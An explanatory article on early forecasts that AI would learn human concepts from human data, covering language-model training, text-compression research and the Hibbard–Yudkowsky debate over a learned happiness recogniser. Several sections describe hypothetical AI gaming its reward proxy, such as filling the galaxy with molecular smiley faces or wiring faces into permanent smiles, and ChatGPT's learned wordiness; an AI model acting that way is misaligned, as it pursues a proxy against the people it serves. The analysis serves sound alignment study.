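# Early forecasts that AI would learn human concepts from human data

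## What it means to predict that AI would learn human concepts

Between 1999 and 2020, some computer scientists, philosophers and independent writers argued that a machine trained on what people write and do would learn human concepts, and perhaps human values too. A concept here is a way of grouping things, such as "happy person" or "theft", that a person or a machine uses to predict and decide. The argument departed from the older practice in AI research of writing knowledge by hand as rules. It also offered a way around the safety worry that nobody could write down what people value completely enough for a powerful machine to follow. The machine would instead infer people's values from data, which is called value learning.

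Engineers have since built machines that learn from enormous amounts of human text, so it is possible to compare the old forecasts with real systems. The comparison is hard because "AI will learn human concepts" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The forecasts also span two decades, during which the evidence available to forecasters changed a great deal.

### How developers make a language model

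A language model is a system trained to predict text, which also lets it produce text. It runs on a neural network, which has many layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training procedure adjusts these connections whenever the network makes mistakes, and that over many examples the network forms representations, which are internal patterns that stand for features of the data. Programmers do not write rules for what the network should detect. In a network for images, the early layers typically learn to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns for faces or objects.

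Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers run a great mass of mostly unlabelled text through the network, which has to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced the company OpenAI's first GPT model, wrote this goal as a quantity to maximise:

L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

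Here U is the training text, u₁, u₂ and so on are its successive words or word fragments, k is how many earlier pieces the network uses to predict the next one, and Θ is all the adjustable numbers in the network. P is the probability the network assigns to the piece that came next in the text. Training changes Θ to raise these probabilities.

Meaning helps with the prediction even though it doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a woman in a story opens a letter and reads that her missing son is alive. She is more likely to cry with relief in the next sentence than to shrug. A network with some internal pattern for what the news means to her will predict that sentence better than one that has only counted which words occur together. Several of the forecasts rest on a version of this argument.

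Pretraining produces what developers call a base model, which continues text. This is different from doing what a user asks. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a further-trained version of its model GPT-3, gives an example. Given a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, InstructGPT began an explanation, while GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. GPT-3's output was reasonable as a prediction, because one such request might well appear with others on a web page.

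The difference came from post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked competing answers to another set of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. They then trained the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that the reward model scores highly more likely. This last step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, because the reward model scored the answers instead of the contractors.

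The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data liked InstructGPT's answers about as much. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had matched the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values."

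The two stages remain in use. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic described training its model Claude Opus 5 on web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, and then post-training it towards the values in a written constitution. A language model can therefore learn both from the enormous record of what people have written for their own purposes and from a much smaller body of examples and judgments that people supply to train it.

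### Recognising, representing and acting

Suppose someone builds a machine and asks it to make people happy. Saying that the machine "has learned the concept of happiness" could mean at least three different things.

The weakest version of the prediction is that the machine would recognise happy people. Engineers could train a network on photographs labelled "happy" and "not happy" until it sorted new photographs correctly. Such a network might rely entirely on the shape of the mouth. It would then count a smiling but nervous job applicant as happy and miss someone dozing contentedly, and it would contain nothing about why people want to be happy or what they would give up for it. It could still score highly on a recognition test. The first GPT, after extra training on labelled examples, reached 91.3% accuracy on a standard test of telling positive sentences from negative ones. That result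 is good evidence that it could recognise positive sentences, but doesn't by itself show what else it had learned.

A stronger claim is that the machine represents what people value, in a form that other training can use. The happiness machine would then have internal patterns that distinguish relief from politeness and reflect, for example, that most people would rather hear bad news about their children than be kept cheerful by a lie. Researchers can look for patterns of this general kind in a language model's activations, the many intermediate numbers it computes to produce its output. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model that represents an emotion doesn't necessarily represent what people value. It could represent joy very well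 and have no information about whether people would want joy that came from a drug in the water supply.

The requirement that the representation be "in a form that other training can use" is demanding. When developers train one system to score highly according to another, the training reinforces whatever scores highly, including things the second system scores wrongly. If the happiness representation gives a frozen grin the highest score, training will push towards frozen grins. A representation can therefore be accurate on ordinary cases and still be a poor training target. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build AI around a learned recogniser of happiness was later disputed over this problem.

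The strongest claim is that the machine acts on its representation of what people value. A pretrained network might predict in detail which words would comfort a new widow and which would wound her, since novels and letters are full of both. But training it to predict text doesn't favour the comforting ones. GPT-3 is a similar example, though it concerns instructions rather than values. OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training could be seen as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, since this training used less than 2% as much computing power and data as pretraining. On that reading, GPT-3 already had most of what it needed to explain the moon landing to a child, but when asked to do so, it produced a list of requests.

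Further training can also tie a machine's actions to a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its makers want. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it reported that the model was often too wordy, partly because the people who ranked its answers preferred longer ones that looked more comprehensive. Wordiness does little harm, but a happiness machine trained on people's reports of how happy they feel could similarly learn to produce good reports whether or not people are happy.

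People arguing about AI have often failed to separate these claims. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI risk, gave a deliberately rough caricature of one exchange. One side said that language models had turned out to have common sense, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, had been wrong about how hard it would be for a machine to understand human values. The institute's side answered that its argument had always been about getting a machine to care about human values. Evidence that a machine understands these values is therefore not enough to show that it cares about them.

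### What a forecaster could have known, and when

Each advance in the technology made some forecasts easier. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, January 2013) described a way to learn word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words, with little computation. One of its networks predicted a word from the four words on either side of it, and another predicted the surrounding words from the one in the middle. Words used in similar contexts ended up with similar numbers, and high-quality vectors took less than a day to learn from 1.6 billion words. Simple arithmetic on the vectors reflected relations of meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "queen". The idea of word vectors was much older, as the paper acknowledged,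 but anyone writing after 2013 could point to a machine that had learned some of the meaning of words by predicting text.

GPT followed in 2018. Radford and colleagues pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, and after further training for each task, it beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 language tests. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and do rudimentary translation and summarization without training aimed at those tasks, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

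GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted a system that could learn a new task as people do, from a short request in ordinary language, such as a request to say whether a sentence describes something happy or something sad. GPT-3 could often do such tasks from an instruction and a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, although it still struggled on some tests of reading and inference. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave the general public a model post-trained on human rankings.

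Some of the forecasts that people now call early look less early against these dates. Hibbard's proposal did precede the 2013 word vectors by more than a decade, but the engineer K. Eric Drexler published his in January 2019, a few weeks before GPT-2. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* appeared that October, when GPT-2 was already public, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth posted the essay "Alignment by Default" in August 2020, less than three months after the GPT-3 paper. By then it took little foresight to claim that a network could learn many human concepts from text. It was still an open question whether such a network would represent human values well enough for the representation to be usable, or whether it would act on those values.

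### Five questions to put to a forecast

1. When did the author publish it? The date fixes which of the systems above the author could have seen. Where someone revised a claim over the years, each version needs its own date, since a later restatement can borrow precision from events.

2. Which human data did it name? Photographs of faces, recorded voices, novels, the whole written record and the ratings of paid contractors are all human data. A forecaster who named the written record was describing something like pretraining, and one who named ratings something like post-training. A forecaster who said only that machines would learn "from us" had described almost any system that anyone might build.

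3. Which learning method did it name? The same library of books could feed a program that extracts facts into a database, a program that works out the goals behind characters' behaviour, or a network that predicts the next word. Only the last of these is how developers pretrain language models, so a forecast can be right about the data and wrong about the method.

4. Did it claim that the machine would recognise human concepts, represent human values in a usable form, or act on them? Authors did not always say, and sometimes one has to work it out from what the rest of the argument needs.

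5. Was it a prediction, a proposal or a conditional, and how confident was the author? "Machines that read will come to know what happiness is" is a prediction, and events can refute it. "We should train machines to recognise happiness and reward them for causing it" is a proposal. It may be unwise, or nobody may try it, but it does not become false in the way a prediction does. "If a machine learns mainly from text, its concepts will resemble ours" is a conditional, and systems that learn in some other way are no evidence against it. As for confidence, an author who gives a probability has said something that readers can check more closely than a "may" or a "plausibly", even if the probability turns out to be badly off.

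## Text prediction as a test of intelligence, 1999 to 2017

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, published an experiment to measure how predictable English is. It had much the same form as the pretraining of a language model, except that a person did the predicting. Decades later, a few researchers began to argue that a machine able to predict text as well as people do would need most of the knowledge that people express in words, though they said much less about values. They had found the training objective of today's language models years before anyone could make it work on a large scale.

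### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon described asking a subject to guess a passage they had never read, one symbol at a time, from the 26 letters and the space. After a wrong guess, Shannon gave the correct symbol, and the subject guessed the next one with all the text so far in view. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 symbols correctly. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in many ways. In another version, the subject kept guessing each symbol until the answer was right, and the first guess was correct for 79 of 102 symbols.

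Shannon converted these guesses into bits per letter. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would carry about 4.8 bits. Shannon had earlier used statistics on runs of up to eight letters to estimate about 2.3 bits per letter. A subject who could see the previous 100 letters predicted much better than those statistics did, and from the subject's guesses Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

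He attributed the subjects' success to their knowledge of words, idioms, clichés and grammar. Knowing how people behave also helps a reader guess what comes next, and the experiment didn't separate the two kinds of knowledge.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Shannon also saw that a good predictor can shorten a text. When a dash replaces every letter the subject guesses correctly, most of the passage appears to be missing. But an exact twin of the subject would make the same guesses, and so could restore the passage by guessing at each dash.

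A computer program can take the place of the twin. The program gives every possible next word a probability p, and the word that actually comes next then costs −log₂ p bits to store. Suppose a story reads: "Tom knocked red wine all over his host's carpet. He turned to her and said", and the next word is "sorry". A program with some internal pattern for the norm that people apologise for damage might give "sorry" a probability of 1/4. A program that has only counted which words tend to follow "said" might give it 1/1024. The costs are:

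−log₂(1/4) = 2 bits

−log₂(1/1024) = 10 bits

Using the norm saves eight bits on this one word. The compressed size of a text is the sum of the bits used for each word, so a program that captures many such regularities produces a smaller file.

Arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal length. The compressor starts with the line from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next word a slice as wide as its probability, so "sorry" takes up a quarter of the line. It divides that slice among the words that could come after "sorry", and continues this way to the end of the text. The width of the last slice is the product of all the probabilities, and the compressed file is a binary fraction that falls inside it. A narrower slice takes more digits to specify. The decompressor runs the same prediction program, draws the same slices and recovers the words.

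The first GPT's training objective was a sum of log P over the words of a text. A compressor's file size is the same sum with a minus sign, so raising the sum shrinks the file. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) concluded that developers already train language models for maximum compression. Conversely, any compressor implies a set of predictions, in which the most probable next words are those that would add least to the file.

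### Mahoney's alternative to the Turing test

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, proposed an alternative to the Turing test in a one-page paper, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney argued that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as completing "Roses are ___". Compression would be the harder test, because a machine might fool the judge by always giving the most common answer, but an ideal compressor has to get the probability of every answer right. Compression would also give an exact score without a judge.

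Mahoney ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, cut down to Shannon's 27 symbols. The best program needed 1.86 bits per character for the first book and 1.94 for the second, compared with an upper estimate of 1.3 for people. He then damaged the texts by swapping letters within words, whole words, or whole phrases. The better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning. Phrase order is a crude stand-in for meaning, but the result suggested that better compression would depend on more than spelling.

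In a later essay, Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, explained how a predictor could hold a conversation. If a machine can compute the probability P of any string of text, then the probability that a person would answer question q with answer a is

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. The machine picks its replies according to these probabilities. This is a good description of how people later got answers from base models such as GPT-3, by giving them a question to continue. It assumes that an answer is what usually follows a question, and the moon-landing prompt was a case where GPT-3 predicted something else.

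Mahoney also chose the right kind of machine, a neural network. *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* (Mahoney, 2000) describes a compressor built around a small network that learned to predict text as it processed it, an approach Mahoney credited to Schmidhuber and Heil (1996). In the 2006 essay, he dismissed hand-coded knowledge as a method that had failed for 50 years, but he still called it an open question whether a machine could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. He thought a machine could probably learn from words whatever a test in words could check, just as a blind person can say what colour the sky is.

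Mahoney was further off about how much text AI would need. A web page on his doctoral work, *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, estimated that solving AI would take between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from 2024, on up to 9 trillion word fragments. At four or five characters each, that is around 4,000 times the top of his range. In 2006 Mahoney argued against using a test file larger than a gigabyte, partly because a program with too much text could count how often phrases occur instead of learning rules. Developers of language models later got their best results by training on far more text.

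### The Hutter Prize

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a contest in 2006. Entrants had to compress the first 100 million bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia so that a program could restore every character. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, argues that compressing data requires finding its regularities, and that Wikipedia is a good snapshot of what people know. Hutter's list of questions and answers, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, illustrates this with a passage on web-page code from which he removed 12 words. A reader with no English could guess a few of them by matching patterns, but would have to be able to count to fill in "two" in a sentence that goes on to list two types of reference.

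Progress was steady and slow. Mahoney's own program set the starting mark of 1.466 bits per character in March 2006, and the record had fallen to 1.319 by May 2007. In *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Baldrson announced that compression had almost reached human performance, using Shannon's upper figure of 1.3 as the threshold. The next winner passed that threshold in 2009 with 1.278 bits, but the program was still just a file compressor. Shannon had measured plain prose in 27 symbols, while the Wikipedia file contains markup that is easy to compress. Mahoney had noted in 2006 that nobody knew how well people could predict that file.

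The contest's rules also kept out the systems that would have supported its premise. An entry's score includes the size of the decompressor, because otherwise someone could hide a copy of Wikipedia inside it. This rule severely penalises large trained networks. Delétang and colleagues (Hutter among them) used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia. The file shrank to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% using gzip, a common compression program. With the model's parameters included, the total was 1,408.9% of the original size, or about 14 times as large.

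*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, accepts the theory but finds that, for this reason, the contest had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. In one of its examples, a model is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves a hundredth of a bit on every byte, so it would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to break even. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, a message from one of the contest's organisers, still claimed credit, saying that the winners had predicted the next token "many years before predicting the next token was cool." This is true, and it is evidence that the contest chose a good objective, but people outside the contest discovered that very large networks would learn so much from it.

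### The sentiment neuron

In April 2017 OpenAI published a result that gave the argument its best early support. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network read one character at a time, kept a running summary of the review in 4,096 units, each holding one number, and predicted the next character. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

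The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to tell positive text from negative using the 4,096 numbers. It reached 91.8% accuracy on a standard set of sentences from film reviews, where the previous best was 90.2%. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 232 labelled sentences to match the earlier system, which had used 6,920.

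The classifier relied heavily on a single unit, whose value rose as a review became more approving and fell as it became more critical. On a set of longer film reviews, this unit alone separated positive from negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The researchers also fixed the unit's value while the network wrote its own reviews. The network wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!" when the unit was set to positive, and complaints about wasted money when it was set to negative.

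OpenAI wrote that it was "very surprised" and that it believed large networks trained to predict the next step in their data would do this generally. Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the concept had appeared in such a clean form, but suggested that a reviewer's opinion is very useful for predicting the rest of a review. This is the wine-on-the-carpet argument, now supported by results from a trained network. They also stressed how much depended on the data, and thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on romance and fantasy books to capture the exact sentiment of a review. A year later the first GPT, which had learned from books, did about as well on a similar test, but only after extra training.

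The "sentiment neuron" was less important than its name suggested. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit and retrained the classifier, and accuracy on the film-review sentences moved from 91.76% to 91.87%. Most random sets of 100 units did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The network had therefore learned about approval, but the information was spread across many units. They also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52%. This result is more troubling for anyone who hopes to use such a representation as a goal, because a program trained to score well on this classifier could have learned to end everything it wrote with "Wonderful".

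### How far the argument reaches

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four language models on Shannon's prediction game, using real text. With 100 characters of context, the average number of bits needed to encode each character fell within Shannon's bounds. This number kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so the models were using connections across several pages. During training, one model learned short-range patterns quickly and long-range ones much more slowly. This fits the idea that models trained on prediction learn spelling and grammar first, and only later learn whatever holds a long text together.

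Mahoney's central claim, that predicting text is hard enough to teach a machine a great deal about the world, has held up well. But a score in bits doesn't show which concepts produced it, since predicting a closing bracket better can save as many bits as predicting an apology better. A machine also doesn't have to think as people do to predict text very well. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that text on the internet probably includes lists in which the product of two primes comes before the primes. Whoever wrote such a list could start with the primes and multiply them, but a predictor has to factor the product, which is much harder.

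Prediction also rewards knowledge of a norm only to the extent that people in the text follow it. If Tom has behaved badly for three chapters, a good predictor will assign a lower probability to "sorry" and a higher one to an excuse. It needs to represent both what the norm requires and how often someone like Tom ignores it, but nothing in its objective marks what the norm requires as better. John Wentworth made this point in general form in 2020.

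The compression researchers did not claim that a machine that learned to predict human text would share human goals. Mahoney's 2006 essay borrows Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, which compresses its observations to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a separate signal, such as money in Mahoney's example. Hutter's answers to questions about his compression prize also define intelligence as compression together with "utility maximization", but the prize measures only the compression. In these terms, a machine could learn from Wikipedia what people care about and use that knowledge to pursue something else. OpenAI presented the sentiment neuron as a way to reduce the number of labelled examples needed and drew no lesson from it about safety, though its researchers had shown that they could set the unit to produce negative text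 as easily as positive text.

Mahoney later warned in *The Future of AI* (2025) that AI will kill people "by giving us everything we want", leaving each person alone in a virtual world where machines grant every wish except happiness. In this forecast, disaster follows even though the machines know what people ask for and act on it.

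## Hibbard's learned recogniser of happiness and the dispute over it, 2001 to 2008

Unlike the compression researchers, who treated a machine's goals as separate from what it learned, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to base the goals on something the machine had learned. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a three-page column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that engineers train a machine to recognise human happiness and then use the recogniser as the source of a more powerful machine's values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a machine built this way would destroy the world. Their dispute was largely about what a machine can learn from examples, and later systems have settled part of it.

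### A machine that values happiness

Hibbard expected people to build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and machines much more intelligent than people soon afterwards. He started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought governing a machine by laws was like building intelligence out of hand-written rules, which didn't work. Animals learn because some outcomes feel good and others feel bad, so he wanted to give machines emotions that would guide their learning.

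The plan had three steps:

1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.

2. They hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values. Such a machine receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy.

3. The machine also learns to predict how happy people will be in the future, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and it treats these predictions as values too. It could do the same for health and wealth.

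Hibbard gave no equations, but the core of the design is easy to write down. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be what the machine's cameras and microphones pick up at successive moments, and let h be the score that the recogniser gives each of them. The machine chooses its actions to make this sum as large as possible:

E[h(x₁) + γh(x₂) + γ²h(x₃) + …]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later moments count slightly less. If a household robot brings an old man his tea and he looks happier, h is high, and the robot learns to bring tea. If a visit from his daughter would make him happier in the long run, a robot that predicts well will phone her. All of the robot's values are in h, which the engineers trained and then froze.

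Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values that served its own interests.

Two decades later, InstructGPT's reward model had much the same role as Hibbard's recogniser. His proposal needed all three claims about human concepts to be true. The simple machine had to recognise happiness, its recogniser had to be good enough to use as a goal, and the powerful machine had to act on that goal as people would want.

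### Mannequins, mothers and a second design

In May 2003 Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued on a public mailing list. Yudkowsky wrote that a recogniser trained on faces, voices and body language would classify people given a drug he called "euphoride" as happy, and would do the same for quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the design would appear to work until the machine had the power to replace people with mannequins, so nobody would get a warning.

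Hibbard (2003) answered that this described a machine with only reflexes. An intelligent machine, he argued, would build a model of the world that connected happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, whose liking for its mother's warmth, milk and smiles grows into a much richer set of values about her. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice mattered a great deal to him, but he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

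This is a forecast that a capable machine would come to represent what makes people happy, and it has held up well. But it doesn't fully defend the design, because in the formula above the machine's model of the world helps it to predict x, while h still gives the score. The model could correctly represent that people want families and freedom, and h could still give mannequins the highest score. Hibbard didn't want a doll, because he loved his wife and not just the sound of her voice. He assumed that a machine's values would grow from simple to rich in the same way, but did not explain what in the design would make this happen.

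Hibbard changed the design the following year in a conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*. He argued that a frozen recogniser would be less safe in a changing world, especially once intelligent machines were changing it. In the new design, one set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement. Another set would learn how to act, reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognised. If a common medical treatment later left people with stiff faces, and they started to show pleasure by tapping their fingers, the 2001 machine would go on treating them as miserable. The 2004 machine could guess what the tapping meant and learn from their agreement.

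Hibbard also adjusted the scoring. The machine would give great weight to long-term happiness, so that it would not ruin people's lives for immediate pleasure, and it would count unhappiness more heavily than happiness. It might also keep counting the dead at the lowest possible score, so that it would have no incentive to kill unhappy people. These rules block failures that Hibbard had thought of, but they are open to his own objection to Asimov's laws, that a very intelligent machine might find loopholes nobody had thought of.

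### Why examples cannot fix a concept

Yudkowsky (2006) used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. If so, a machine with enough power might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In an email to Hibbard on 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky said other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and he had chosen Hibbard's because it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

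Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a well-known story. The US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, and researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky doubted that this had ever happened, though his argument doesn't depend on whether it did. He had found several versions of the story but no original source, and called it a parable that "might or might not be fact".

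In August 2008 Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, gave a mathematical version of the objection. Take a black-and-white image that is 256 pixels wide and 256 pixels high. It has 65,536 pixels, each of them black or white, so the number of possible images is

2^65536

which has 19,729 digits. For the purposes of the argument, a concept such as "smile" is a way of sorting every possible image into "yes" and "no". Each image can go either way, so the number of possible concepts is

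2^(2^65536)

The same reasoning is easier to follow with images of two pixels by two. There are 2⁴ = 16 such images, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining sortings, so after ten examples, 2⁶ = 64 still fit. Each of the six unlabelled images is under "yes" in 32 of those sortings and under "no" in the other 32, so the ten examples alone give no information about which label is right.

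Nobody can label every possible photograph of a face, so a machine that classifies new photographs correctly must favour some ways of sorting them over others before it sees any examples. Researchers call this preference the machine's inductive bias. Yudkowsky concluded that learning from labelled examples is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

The mathematics is correct, but it can't show that a network will fail to learn a concept, because the same argument applies to handwritten digits, which neural networks could already read in 2008. It shows that success depends on the network's bias. Someone has to train and test a particular kind of network to find out what bias it has.

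Yudkowsky's own example involved two collections of images. The first was the training data, and the second was what the machine might meet after it became superintelligent, including nanofactories, imaginary factories that build things on a molecular scale. Two ways of sorting the images fit the training data equally well:

| Images | In the training data? | Sorting Hibbard would want | Rival sorting |
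|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | Yes | Smile | Smile |
| Frowns, cats, a boat and a car | Yes | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A new human smile | No | Smile | Smile |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies and nanofactories | No | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | No | Not a smile | Smile |

Yudkowsky argued that people reject the last pair at once because they know what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting works of art might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. What the concept includes therefore depends on the user's purpose, which the training pictures don't show.

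He added the harder case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether doctors should keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody then was in her condition, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures.

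Yudkowsky thought a machine could go wrong even with a perfect concept of a smile. While it was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it had enough power, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. He thought the 2004 design had the same flaw, because a machine that learned from human agreement might mass-produce whatever its recogniser counted as agreement.

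### Hibbard's defence

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of making contradictory assumptions. He argued that the machine in the smiley-face scenario was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, a difference that even simple networks could learn. He also objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He described reinforcement learning as a framework that many algorithms could fit, including some not yet discovered.

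The charge of contradiction is weak against the 2001 design. In that design, a fairly simple machine produced the recogniser, and a more complex machine tried to get high scores from it. The recogniser could therefore be much less capable than the machine it scored. That machine could understand happiness better than the recogniser and still do whatever scored well, just as a student may understand a subject better than the examiner and still write whatever gets the marks.

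The charge is stronger against the 2004 design, in which the recogniser keeps learning. In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard wrote that people constantly rely on sharing one another's classifications, and that nearly everyone agrees a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it was reinforced for agreeing with their classifications. He now rejected the hard-wired recogniser, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. He thought the newer design was more likely to be safe, but that nobody could prove such a machine would stay friendly for ever.

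Yudkowsky had already distinguished two abilities that Hibbard's reply conflated. He wrote on 12 June that telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a program only has to check whether their pixels are identical. Sorting them into the categories a person has in mind is a different problem, he argued, and greater intelligence would not solve it. He claimed that a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake as the army's network if given the same examples. He also argued that molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as human agreement for the machine.

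Hibbard accepted one correction to his wording from this exchange. He had written that the machine should recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human. Yudkowsky suggested "classify in the same way humans do" instead, because talking about accuracy makes the right answer sound like a property of the picture. After that, they disagreed about how a machine would come to classify as people do, and whether it would do so before it was too powerful to correct.

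### Legg on deep abstractions

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, took a third position in a comment on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that wiring a machine to maximise happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was too shallow to capture what people meant by it. But he thought that forming reliable, deep abstractions was a key to intelligence, perhaps the most important one, so a superintelligent machine would have to be very good at it. He argued that such a machine might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused smiling faces with happy people.

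Yudkowsky replied that no single abstraction is the right one for a given example, since an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and something to sell. He also pointed out that Legg's argument could count against Hibbard. If the machine's reinforcement comes from smiling faces, and the machine can distinguish them from happiness, it will pursue the faces.

In another comment from their exchanges, Legg gave a reason to expect that machines would learn about human morality in particular. People express moral views all the time, in soap operas, in political arguments and on the telephone to a friend who has just gone through a break-up. A machine surrounded by people would need to understand their values to predict what they would do, whether its goal was to deliver them "into paradise" or to eliminate them. The first part of the argument anticipates John Wentworth's claim, developed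 in 2020, that many different learners would arrive at the same concepts because those concepts are useful for prediction.

Legg distinguished more carefully than the other two between what a machine would know and what it would do. He also came closest to naming the right data, though he didn't describe a training method.

### What the labels turned out to be for

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were both arguing about a machine that learns what happiness is from people's labels or agreement. Neither described how machines later learned most human concepts. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, in which happy people appear in millions of situations, together with what made them happy and what they did next.

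Hibbard anticipated part of how language models would learn human concepts. His 2004 paper suggested that a brain learns its model of the world by predicting what its senses will report next, and that it may learn to sort objects into classes in the same way. But he assigned the recognition of happiness to a separate process that learned from agreement. He also expected that most of the reinforcement for learning language would have to come from teachers, and mentioned the common view that "book learning", which makes up almost all of pretraining, is inferior to trial and error.

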